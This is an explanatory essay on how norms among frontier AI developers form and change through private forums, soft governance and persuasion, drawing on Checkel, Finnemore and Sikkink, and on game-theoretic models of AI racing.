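# How norms among frontier AI developers change through closed deliberation and soft governance

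## What norms, soft governance and private forums are

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Few binding rules cover this work. The developers and the officials who oversee them settle much of what counts as acceptable conduct in private meetings and in agreements that no court can enforce. These cover matters such as how long to test a model before release, whom to tell when something goes wrong, and when to hold a model back. Political scientists have studied closed talks for decades, mostly among diplomats, and disagree about how much such talks change. AI developers add a complication because they compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. The question is when closed talks change what companies and states do, and whether they change participants' beliefs or only their calculations about what serves their interests.

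### Norms, laws, habits and policies

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct that others expect a given kind of actor to follow. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) reports broad agreement among scholars on the core of this definition. It emphasises "oughtness", meaning that people who share a norm think it right to conform and wrong not to. A norm can therefore be identified by how people react to conduct. They disapprove when someone breaks the norm, and when someone follows it they either praise the conduct or, once everybody takes the norm for granted, don't react.

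Laws and social norms differ in who enforces them. Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, points out that officials enforce laws because it is their job, whereas ordinary members of the community enforce social norms, and not always to their own advantage. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, notes that many professional norms in computing began as good practice and later became law, while laws on file sharing still conflict with social norms that favour it.

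People keep up a habit regardless of what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which most people would continue even if their neighbours stopped. It also sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of norms, in which people conform on the condition that they believe others conform (an empirical expectation) and believe others think one ought to (a normative expectation). If every frontier developer happened to announce its models on a Tuesday, that would be a habit, and nobody would reproach a company for choosing Friday.

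A company's stated policy can be mistaken for a norm. A developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, starts out as something like what Elster calls a "private norm", a rule that a person adopts to guard against his own weakness of will and that needs nobody else's approval. It becomes part of a norm only if other companies, officials and customers come to expect the same of every developer and think worse of one that drops it. Announcing a rule is not enough to create that expectation. American officials argued for years against commercial cyber espionage, but in Finnemore's account a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

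Finnemore also separates norms from principles, which often leave open who has to do what. "AI should be developed responsibly" is a principle, while "A developer lets outsiders test a frontier model before releasing it" specifies who must act and how, so people can ask who has failed to do it. Negotiators often prefer principles because everyone can agree to them without taking on a definite duty.

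### Who the developers are, and why governments use soft means

No official list of frontier developers exists. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, named the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association he directs: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met American officials on 3 December 2026 as signatories of the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four companies appear on both lists, and none on either list is Chinese. A bill before the American Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would use computing power as the criterion and cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One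 AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

Soft governance means steering conduct through pledges, guidelines, standards, peer review and dialogue that no court can enforce directly. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) describes how others can enforce a voluntary code indirectly. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover, a funder can make it a condition of a grant, a customer can make it a condition of a contract, and a government agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Agreements also vary in how strongly they oblige their parties, how precisely they are worded, and whether an outside body interprets them. A pledge can state exactly what a company will do and still leave the company free to withdraw.

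Governments have three main reasons for relying on soft governance with AI developers. The first is speed. Marchant describes a "pacing problem", in which a technology develops faster than any regulator can write rules for it, and a code of conduct can at least be adopted and revised quickly. The second is limited evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes how policymakers risk fixing bad rules in place if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. Finnemore found similar worries among American officials dealing with cyberspace, who thought treaties were slow and feared locking in a result they would regret. The third is ease of approval, since those officials also liked that a political agreement needed no vote in the Senate.

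Another reason is expertise, since the people who know most about what a frontier model can do work for the company that built it. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, reflects this. Developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims, which Ziosi calls "trust but verify". So even the content of a binding law depends a good deal on what developers think a decent company does. The pool of experts is also small. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

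The third reason is that legislation has stalled, at least in Washington. Members of both parties support rules for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, with one party about to control Congress and the other the White House. Much of the dispute is over whether a federal law should override state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but in November one of its two sponsors published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Meanwhile, states have gone ahead with their own rules. Tam's *United States* lists California's law, in force since January 2026; New York's, which takes effect in January 2027; and an Illinois requirement for yearly independent audits from 2028.

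Marchant predicted in 2019 that no government would regulate AI comprehensively for some time unless a disaster forced it to. Australia may be a mild example of that exception. On 10 November 2026, its government promised binding rules for frontier companies, including independent evaluation of their models. The same day, it released the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. Piper Alderman cautions in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that no draft law exists yet and that the government has not yet said which companies it would cover.

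### Four kinds of private forum

Closed deliberation is an exchange of reasons among a limited group that does not publish its discussion, or publishes it only later. A private forum is a standing or recurring closed meeting of developers, of officials, or of both. A forum need not deliberate. Its members may spend the whole session trading offers, or simply pass on information. Forums differ first of all in who is in the room:

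- Developers only. The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, as set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.
- Developers with a government. The December meeting between American officials and the signatories of the White House Accord is an example. Many developers also keep voluntary one-to-one channels with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body.
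- Governments only. The UN Group of Governmental Experts worked out norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Finnemore observes that many Western states feel more pressure to follow its output than that of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, because they identify with the UN.
- Unofficial dialogues of experts, which a private host convenes without a mandate from any state. The talks behind the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 come near to this. King Charles III invited the participants to Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit conference body, drafted the text.

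The Dumfries House talks went beyond private discussion. After two months of negotiation, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed AI safety pledges, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A private forum's output can also carry more weight than its formal standing suggests. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum and from governments' AI safety institutes often serves the same purpose as a formal international standard. They give this overlap as one reason few companies have adopted the formal standards.

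### Four meanings of norm change

A report that a norm has changed can mean that companies have signed something, act differently, hold new beliefs, or follow the norm even when doing so hurts them. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others. For example, a company may promise to let outsiders test each new model before release, roughly as seven developers promised the White House in 2023, but that promise may be poor evidence that the company will allow the tests when they hurt its interests.

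Signing is the easiest to observe, because there is a dated document with the company's name on it. Anyone can read the wording to check, for example, whether the company chooses its own testers or whether a limited preview counts as a release. But signing requires little commitment. Saudi Arabia, as Finnemore notes, has signed the international convention against discrimination towards women, and states attach reservations to treaties to escape what they have agreed to. Marchant likewise complains that voluntary codes are often too vague for anyone to measure compliance, and that a company may join one only to look as if it were dealing with a problem.

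To see whether the company acts on its promise, an observer needs to know when the testers got access, what they were allowed to try, and whether the launch waited for their findings. The observer also needs to know what the company did before the promise, because a company that had always hired outside testers changes nothing by continuing to do so. If companies that never signed start hiring testers in the same month, the promise probably didn't cause the change. Binding law also makes the norm's influence harder to identify. Once Australia compels independent evaluation, a company's compliance there will be weak evidence of its commitment to the norm.

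Believing in the norm means that the people who run the company think it wrong to release an untested model. Nobody can observe this directly, and Finnemore and Sikkink accept that researchers will only ever have indirect evidence of norms, as they do of interests or threats. They look for that evidence in the reasons people give. Their example is the American government's explanation of why it had to go on using landmines in Korea. If the government had recognised no norm against landmines, it would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips the outside test and publishes an excuse has recognised the norm.

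People can recognise a norm without agreeing with it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of the Ik, a starving people who knew the norm of sharing food but hunted alone so that they would not have to share their catch. A developer that relabels a launch as a "research preview" to avoid testing would be doing much the same. Better signs of conviction are things the company does unasked, such as testing models that it uses only in-house or circulating internal memos in which managers defend the test on its merits.

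What people think others expect of them often predicts their behaviour when their own opinion does not, according to the research that the encyclopedia reviews. People can also be badly wrong about what others think. In one survey, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. If developers are in the same position, each ready to wait for outside testers but convinced that its rivals are not, a closed meeting could change what all of them do by correcting those guesses, without changing anyone's view of right and wrong.

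The last meaning can be seen only when a situation tests it. Suppose a rival launches a comparable model and the testers ask for six more weeks. If the company waits, it loses customers, and its delay is much stronger evidence than its signature was. Even then, the company may be convinced, or it may fear the headlines if it is caught. Internalisation, which means holding a norm as one's own, implies following it when doing so is against one's interests and nobody is watching. A clean test therefore needs both conditions, and outsiders can seldom see what a company does when it is unobserved.

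Not every company moves through the four meanings in order. Finnemore remarks that people wear neckties without liking them. Firms likewise conform to norms that irritate them because they want to keep their standing. A company can also follow a norm without signing a commitment to it, or sincerely believe in outside testing and still abandon it in a bad quarter.

### Why closed talks are hard to study

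Norms leave what Finnemore and Sikkink call "an extensive trail of communication", and most research on norms follows that trail. Closed meetings leave one too, but outsiders cannot read it. They can see who took part, what positions the participants held beforehand, and what followed, such as a statement, a signature or later conduct. After the meeting of 3 December, the White House named the companies present and gave dates, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor. It did not report who had objected to what, or whether any argument had changed anyone's mind. Other talks become known through the press. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report in *The Information* that the three rivals were planning a joint standards body, but readers cannot tell which side of the talks such a report reflects.

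There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum's members exchange details of how to defeat a model's safeguards, which should not be published. Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it in confidence.

The same result can have different causes. If two rivals both begin outside testing after a closed meeting, one may have persuaded the other, they may have agreed to testing in exchange for some other concession, or each may have feared looking careless by comparison. Both may also have been reacting to a new law or a recent accident, in which case they would have done the same without meeting. Companies that attend are also likely to be those already in favor of such measures, so a simple comparison with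 absentees would overstate the forum's effect.

Interviewing participants helps, within limits. Roberts and Ziosi used interviews because standards bodies, despite their formal procedures and public role, publish very little about who proposed or drafted a standard, and nobody keeps a public record of who has adopted which standards. They also interviewed people who use standards, because those who write them have a stake in their own institution. Private forums of AI developers have fewer formal procedures than standards bodies, and their members have more money at stake.

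Because these discussions are private, researchers have studied them indirectly in several ways. Theories of persuasion and socialisation describe the conditions under which talk should change minds, which gives investigators something to look for. Researchers use formal models of competition to work out whether a company that wanted to keep a norm could afford to, whatever its managers believe. Case studies and surveys of officials provide the most direct evidence about beliefs, but they concern diplomats and civil servants, and they depend on what those people remember and admit. Experiments can isolate the effect of holding a discussion in private, but usually with small stakes. Studies of self-regulation in chemicals, nuclear power and other industries track real conduct over years in which good behaviour cost money. The record of AI pledges covers the frontier developers themselves and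 shows what they signed and, less completely, what they then did. Reports from the AI forums, and from the 2026 talks between rivals, provide the most direct evidence of the discussions themselves, but nearly all of them come from people who took part.

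## Theories of how persuasion and socialisation change conduct

Political scientists have two main explanations for why governments follow norms. Rationalists think that governments weigh threats, rewards and reputation, and that meetings don't change what their delegates want. Constructivists think that people can also come to want different things by talking to one another. Checkel (2001), in *Why Comply?*, holds that both happen, so researchers should work out the circumstances, called scope conditions, in which each is likely.

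### Six mechanisms

Talks can lead a state or a company to follow a norm in at least six ways. In *"Going Native" in Europe?* (2001), Checkel found most of them in one closed committee of nationality experts at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The committee met 17 times between 1992 and 1997 to revise a 1963 treaty that had treated dual nationality as something to prevent. Checkel interviewed members, some of them twice, and asked them to rank four descriptions of what went on: coercion, bargaining, copying and persuasion. He then compared their answers with confidential summaries of the meetings.

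Coercion and payment change the consequences of refusing. One Strasbourg delegate boycotted several meetings and hinted that their country might withhold its contribution to the Council. Rewards can have the same effect as threats. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that some central and eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms would not have complied with them without the prospect of joining the EU and NATO. A government would be using payment if it bought AI services only from developers that accept outside testing, and those developers could still think the tests pointless.

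In bargaining, the parties exchange offers and threats while their preferences stay fixed. One developer might accept outside testing if a rival agrees to report its accidents. The committee in Strasbourg turned to bargaining in late 1995 and 1996, when it had to settle the final text.

Imitation requires even less thought. Delegates from countries that had just joined the Council mostly listened during the early meetings and seemed content to copy whatever the committee treated as good practice. Many knew little about nationality law, and copying saved them from having to work out a position. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who studied Chinese arms control diplomats, calls this mimicking, in which people in unfamiliar surroundings borrow a group's language and habits as a safe first response. A young AI company might copy the headings of a rival's safety framework for the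 same reason.

Johnston distinguishes mimicking from social influence, in which people conform to gain status or avoid shame while privately keeping their own view. Finnemore and Sikkink cite experiments in which people made plainly false statements to avoid disagreeing with their group. Social influence works only when people value their audience's opinion. A chief executive may ignore criticism from campaigners but still dislike looking reckless to the heads of other laboratories.

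Role-playing means following a norm because others in the setting expect it of someone in that position. The Strasbourg delegates were both national officials and experts. Speaking as experts, they agreed in a closed session that the treaty should set a European standard instead of compiling national laws. Some may have believed this, while others may have said it because experts on such committees talk that way.

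The last mechanism is argumentative persuasion, which Checkel defines as a social process that changes attitudes about cause and effect without overt coercion. He distinguishes it from manipulation, such as a politician's efforts to steer a mass public. Three people he interviewed about the Strasbourg committee named, without prompting, the same few delegates as having changed others' minds by argument. At least two members of the committee's small working party changed their positions on dual nationality, but another attended about 34 days of meetings over nearly four years without changing position at all.

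Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, reduces the list to three mechanisms: strategic calculation, role-playing and "normative suasion", his later name for argumentative persuasion. Strategic calculation covers threats, payments, bargains and the pursuit of status, because actors can weigh social rewards as they weigh money. He counts role-playing and persuasion as internalisation because in both the actor has stopped calculating. But a role-player has absorbed only what the position requires and may drop it on leaving. In *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation* (2004), he links the three mechanisms to different degrees of cooperation, with persuasion producing the deepest.

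### Arguing and bargaining

The German political scientist Thomas Risse, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, distinguished arguing from bargaining in *Let's Argue!* (2000). When people bargain, a statement counts because of what the speaker can do if the others refuse, whereas when they argue, it counts if it survives challenge. Listeners may dispute whether its facts are true, whether the norm it appeals to is right, and whether the speaker means it. Everyone must also be willing to lose the argument. E-International Relations' *Deliberation and Strategic Action* makes this willingness central to deliberation, in which participants accept that new information or a better argument may show they were mistaken.

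Suppose two developers are discussing a delay before release. "We will wait six weeks if you do" is an offer, and the other company can accept it even if it thinks the wait is a waste of time. "Two weeks is too short, because our testers found this flaw only in the fifth week" is an argument. The other company can check the claim against its own experience, and if the claim holds up, the company has a reason to wait whatever its rival does.

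Real talks mix bargaining and arguing, and wording is a poor guide to which is happening because people often present demands as matters of principle. Risse responds by studying what people say and leaving aside what they privately think. Checkel objects in *Persuasion in International Institutions* that an observer who looks only at speech cannot tell someone who is convinced from someone who uses good arguments tactically.

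Some scholars reply that the difference matters less than it seems. Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that someone who appeals to the common good for selfish reasons has to restrain their selfishness to stay credible. Some of Risse's allies add that the pretence may in time turn into belief. Checkel would want a theory of how this happens and a documented case. But even if beliefs don't change, hypocrisy can restrain conduct as long as there is an audience.

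He also thinks Habermas gives too much weight to the quality of the argument. In his fieldwork experience, a sound argument fails when a weak debater makes it or when the listener has firm beliefs against it. His own theory therefore focuses on the people and the setting.

### Checkel's five conditions

In *Why Comply?*, Checkel lists five conditions under which argumentative persuasion is more likely to work:

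1. The listener is in a new and uncertain situation, because the issue is new or because there has been a crisis or a serious policy failure. People whose usual answers have stopped working have a motive to examine new information.
2. The listener has few ingrained beliefs that contradict the message. Novices have no earlier position to defend and less to unlearn.
3. The persuader has authority within a group to which the listener belongs or wants to belong. Listeners tend to assume that such a person knows the subject and shares their aims, and they want the group's acceptance.
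4. The persuader reasons with the listener and does not lecture or demand. A demand makes people think about the price of refusing, and a lecture gives them no chance to raise the objection that is holding them back.
5. The two meet in a less politicised, more insulated, private setting. There a delegate can admit a doubt or give up a position without supporters at home calling it surrender.

He drew these conditions from laboratory research in social psychology, whose findings sometimes conflict, and he calls them preliminary. His cases, Germany and Ukraine in *Why Comply?* and the Strasbourg committees in other work, are too few to show which conditions matter most, because several tend to be present together. Some are also hard to measure, such as how insulated a meeting is. He later added group size, after finding that people in Strasbourg argued more in the working party of about ten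 than in the full committee of up to 35.

Checkel warns that persuasion can also worsen people's judgment. Experiments have repeatedly found that discussion in small groups strengthens members' sense of belonging. That closeness can lead to groupthink, in which members stop testing one another's assumptions. Checkel treats groupthink as a harmful kind of social learning. An argument can meet his conditions for successful persuasion and still be wrong. AI developers meeting in private could persuade one another that an inadequate test was good enough, with no outsider present to object.

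Checkel's preference for privacy is also disputed. Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink studied how governments came to accept human rights norms and concluded that publicity mattered more. In their account, a leader who endorses rights in public gives critics words to quote back at him, finds it increasingly hard to retreat, and eventually comes to believe in the norm. Checkel accepts that public promises can trap a politician but does not see how this would make him believe in them. The two claims may concern different things, since privacy could help people change their minds and publicity could help hold them to what they have said. Experimenters have tested parts of this.

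Frontier developers meet some of the five conditions better than others. The risks of their newest models are new and uncertain, and many of their staff belong to one research community whose leading figures have authority across companies. But senior managers are not novices, and most already have firm views about how dangerous their models are. Competition also weakens the trust that gives a persuader authority. A Strasbourg delegate who argued for dual nationality had no commercial stake in whether Germany agreed. In contrast, rivals know that a developer arguing for a six-week delay may gain a great deal if they observe one.

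Checkel also acknowledges that he models persuasion in only one direction, from a persuader with settled views to a listener. Rival developers, however, all try to persuade one another. He concedes that by focusing on small groups he gives less attention to power, and he asks whether persuasion in international bodies ever goes against the wishes of strong states. If a developers' forum always reached outcomes that suited its largest member, it would be doubtful that the quality of discussion explained them.

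### The life cycle of a norm

Checkel's conditions concern the interaction between a persuader and a listener. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how a norm spreads through a population of states in three stages, each driven by different motives.

In the first stage, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others that a familiar practice is wrong. The Swiss banker Henry Dunant did this after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to convince military commanders that captured doctors were not spoils of war and that armies could protect the wounded and still win. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain the motives of such people without referring to empathy, altruism and belief in the cause. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, which shapes the norms they can promote. At the World Bank, economists resisted norms about basic human needs because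 nobody could put figures on many of the costs and benefits.

A norm may then reach a tipping point. In the cases Finnemore and Sikkink reviewed, this seldom happened before about a third of all states had adopted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but only by 1930 had twenty states, roughly a third of the total, granted women the vote. Some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Many of these later adopters acted without strong pressure from their own suffrage organisations, which no country had done before 1930. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms tip or when to expect it.

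During the second stage, the cascade, states that have adopted the norm use praise, censure and sometimes sanctions to press others to adopt it. The latecomers respond mainly because they want legitimacy, they want to show that they belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Legitimacy matters partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries think of it. By the third stage, internalisation, people follow the norm without discussing it. Professional training and habit help bring this about. Medical schools, for example, teach doctors to put life above all else.

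Persuasion therefore matters most at the start. States that join during a cascade respond mainly to social influence, so most of a norm's followers may never have been persuaded. Some norms never complete the cycle. Temperance, for example, never reached a tipping point, although many suffrage campaigners also campaigned for it.

It is uncertain how well the one-third figure applies to an industry with fewer than a dozen leading firms, since a third of six developers, for example, is only two. Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are "critical", meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Almost every frontier developer meets that test, because a single company that releases dangerous models can defeat the restraint of the rest. The ban on land mines spread without the United States, but countries that gave up mines did not lose customers to those that kept them, as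 AI developers could if they showed restraint and their competitors did not.

### From a persuaded delegate to an organisation

An organisation can send a delegate to every meeting, and the delegate can be persuaded, without the organisation changing what it does. The delegate still has to win over colleagues who did not hear the discussion. Somebody then has to turn the new view into procedures, budgets and job descriptions that remain after the delegate leaves.

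Checkel stresses that delegates arrive with loyalties and habits from home, and they also return to them. A small private meeting, a respected colleague and a patient exchange of reasons may help to persuade a delegate, but all of these may be missing from a budget meeting at headquarters. The Strasbourg delegate who never changed position came from a country whose institutions already embodied the view that nationality belongs to the state alone, and those institutions would have remained even if the delegate had been persuaded.

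In *Why Comply?*, Checkel expects persuasion to matter more where a few insulated officials decide, as in Ukraine in the 1990s, and less where parties, courts and pressure groups all have a say, as in Germany. A company run by a strong founder resembles the insulated case, though investors and large customers can still object. A safety researcher sent as a delegate may be easier to convince about testing but have no power over a launch date, whereas a chief executive has that power but also the firmest views and the most to lose.

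People with power may fail to carry out a norm even after they have been persuaded to accept it. Ukrainian officials who had come to accept the Council of Europe's norms did little to build the bureaucracy that those norms required. Checkel calls this "involuntary noncompliance" because the officials still accepted the norms. Staff turnover also undid some gains. Campaigners welcomed the appointment of one of their own as justice minister in 1995, but he lost the post within two years.

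Talks can change an organisation even if they don't persuade its delegate. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) summarises an argument that international institutions change what a state does by shifting the balance of influence between groups inside it. Exporters, for example, gain from free trade but may be less organised than the firms that compete with imports before their country joins a trade body. Membership gives the exporters a reason to mobilise. Finnemore and Sikkink likewise observe that people with a minority view at home cite international norms to strengthen their position. An agreement among AI developers could similarly give a safety team a written commitment to cite when a product team wants to launch early. The effect should be greatest in companies where the safety team had little influence beforehand.

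### What each mechanism predicts

All six mechanisms produce the same conduct while a company is complying, but they should produce different conduct when circumstances change. Checkel expects compliance out of self-interest to be tenuous, since people "will calculate differently when the incentive structure changes", and internalised compliance to last longer. The same reasoning applies when nobody is watching and when the people involved leave.

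| Mechanism | When incentives reverse | When observation ends | When staff change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion and payment | Compliance stops once refusing pays better | Compliance falls, because nobody can tell whether to punish or pay | Little changes while the threat or reward stands |
| Bargaining | The side that now loses reopens the deal or breaks it | Each side cheats where cheating pays | Successors keep the deal if it still suits the organisation |
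| Imitation | Copying continues until someone notices the cost | Little changes at first, since the copying was not for show | Newcomers copy whatever they find around them |
| Social influence | Conduct holds only while the loss of standing outweighs the gain | Compliance drops quickly | The outcome depends on whether successors value the same audience |
| Role-playing | Habit carries on for a time, then weakens as costs make people reconsider | Conduct continues while people stay in the role | Conduct continues if the organisation trains successors in the role |
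| Argumentative persuasion | Convinced people resist the change, though colleagues may overrule them | Conduct continues | The norm lapses unless they have convinced successors or written it into procedures |

Conduct that people have been persuaded to adopt should survive a change of incentives better than conduct they are rewarded for, but it should be more vulnerable to a change of staff. If a developer's testing policy rests on the convictions of three senior people, the policy is at risk when two of them leave for a rival. Role-playing and conviction are harder to tell apart. If a company keeps testing after customers stop asking about it, its managers may believe in testing, or its testing department may be continuing out of habit.

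### Whether learning new facts explains the same conduct

Rationalists have an alternative explanation for changes that look like persuasion, which is that talks give people new information and they act on it while wanting the same things as before. The usual model is Bayesian updating, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a developer would wait for outside testers if it expected its rival to wait, and it puts the chance of that at 30 per cent. It then learns that the rival has signed a long contract with a testing firm. If a rival that meant to wait would sign such a contract 80 per cent of the time, and one that did not would sign 20 per cent of the time, the revised probability is

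(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

The developer may now decide to wait even though its managers' values have not changed. If the rival had only promised to wait, and a bluffer would have been just as likely to make that promise, the figure would have stayed at 30 per cent.

In *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds*, Moravcsik argues that rationalist theory also predicts persuasion under each of Checkel's conditions. On his account, people in a new situation seek information because they gain more from it. People with few contrary beliefs are easier to persuade because they have less evidence against the new view. Listeners trust a member of their own group because that person shares similar aims and has little reason to mislead them, or they agree because membership requires it. Serious argument works when the speaker backs it with a commitment that requires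 sacrifice, a side payment or a threat. Persuasion works best in settings that strengthen the groups that favour agreement. If both theories predict persuasion under the same conditions, finding it there does not support one theory over the other.

Checkel had anticipated part of this. He grants that a Bayesian could explain the effects of novelty and open-mindedness, but he argues that such learning happens largely regardless of what others say or do in the exchange. His remaining conditions concern who speaks in the exchange, how, and in what company. In his reply to Moravcsik, he adds that researchers can use the five conditions to decide where to look for persuasion, then use interviews and documents to check whether it took place. Someone who only pretends to be convinced should give different reasons in different settings, while someone who only imitates others should have few reasons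 to give.

This reply is only partly successful. The Bayesian developer in the example does respond to its rival's actions, so Checkel understates how much of an exchange a rationalist can account for. Moravcsik also doubts that consistency reveals sincerity, since opportunists are often the best at building a coherent justification. He adds that even sincerity would not settle the question. In his account, Charles de Gaulle probably believed that a grand vision guided his European policy, but French commercial interests determined its content, and de Gaulle adjusted the vision to fit them without noticing a contradiction. An AI executive could likewise sincerely believe in careful testing and still conclude each time that testing should end shortly before a rival's launch.

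The two accounts differ in ways researchers could test. Checkel expects private settings to help persuasion in general. In Moravcsik's account, privacy helps only when publicity would rouse opponents of an agreement, and publicity should work better when it would rouse supporters. The accounts also differ on how much a speaker's manner matters. If Moravcsik is right, a blunt speaker who has already delayed a profitable model should convince rivals more readily than a courteous one who has given up nothing.

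## Formal models of what competition does to an agreed norm

Closed talks could convince every frontier developer that releasing an untested model is wrong, yet each might still release one if it expected to lose customers to a rival that did. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps to show when this would happen. Researchers take what each company wants as given and look for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own.

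### The racing argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability level and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

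A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. In equilibrium these two effects balance. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they balance at a safety level of

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *µ* is the highest capability a team can have. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

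With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would take full precautions. Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a win more dangerous. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers the chance of disaster to 20 per cent.

Surprisingly, better information about rivals also raises the danger in the model. With two teams and the same parameter values, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent when each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent when everyone knows everything. A leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. When enmity is low and skill matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows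 only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others.

On this model, a private forum in which developers compared their progress could make an accident more likely. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements or respond to what a rival does. They also learn only about capability, whereas developers in a forum want to know whether their rivals are keeping to a norm.

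*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the earlier finding about the number of rivals. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. Splitting the same resources among more firms increases the share that goes to speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

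All of this assumes that finishing first brings an advantage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) acknowledge that this advantage may be weak. A company that enters a market later can build on the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want. The race may also have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead for as long as they are in business. The three, all then at OpenAI, therefore present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

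They describe responsible development as a problem of cooperation. Let *q* be the probability that a company's rival cooperates. The company should cooperate if

*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b* > *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × *d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive when companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual restraint, lose less when a rival lets them down, gain less from letting a rival down, or suffer more if everyone defects.

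### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Two laboratories have agreed on a norm of outside testing before release, and each can keep or drop it. If one laboratory drops the norm alone, it gains 10 from launching early and the other loses 30. If both drop it, the competitive gains and losses cancel out. Each laboratory that drops the norm also adds a probability *p* of an accident in which each loses 100. At *p* = 5%, a laboratory that drops the norm alone has an expected gain of 10 − 5 = 5.

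| Accident risk added by each laboratory that drops | Both hold | Drops while rival holds | Holds while rival drops | Both drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −35 | −10 |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −50 | −40 |
| 35% | 0 | −25 | −65 | −70 |

At 5 per cent, a laboratory does better by dropping the norm whatever its rival does. If the rival holds, the laboratory gets 5 by dropping and 0 by holding. If the rival drops, the laboratory loses 10 by dropping too and 35 by holding. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both drop the norm and lose 10 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had kept it.

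At a risk of 20 per cent, a laboratory does better by keeping the norm only if its rival keeps it too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and it has two stable outcomes: both laboratories keep the norm, or both drop it. At 35 per cent, each laboratory does better by keeping the norm whatever its rival does, so neither needs an agreement. With these payoffs, the game changes at risks of 10 and 30 per cent.

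Persuasion about risk can therefore change which game the laboratories are playing. Managers who come to believe that the risk is 20 per cent rather than 5 may have the same goals as before and value profit just as highly, but they no longer want to drop the norm while their rival keeps it. Checkel could call this persuasion, and a rationalist would call it learning. A smaller change in their estimate might have no effect, since at 9 per cent, as at 5, dropping the norm is the better choice whatever the rival does.

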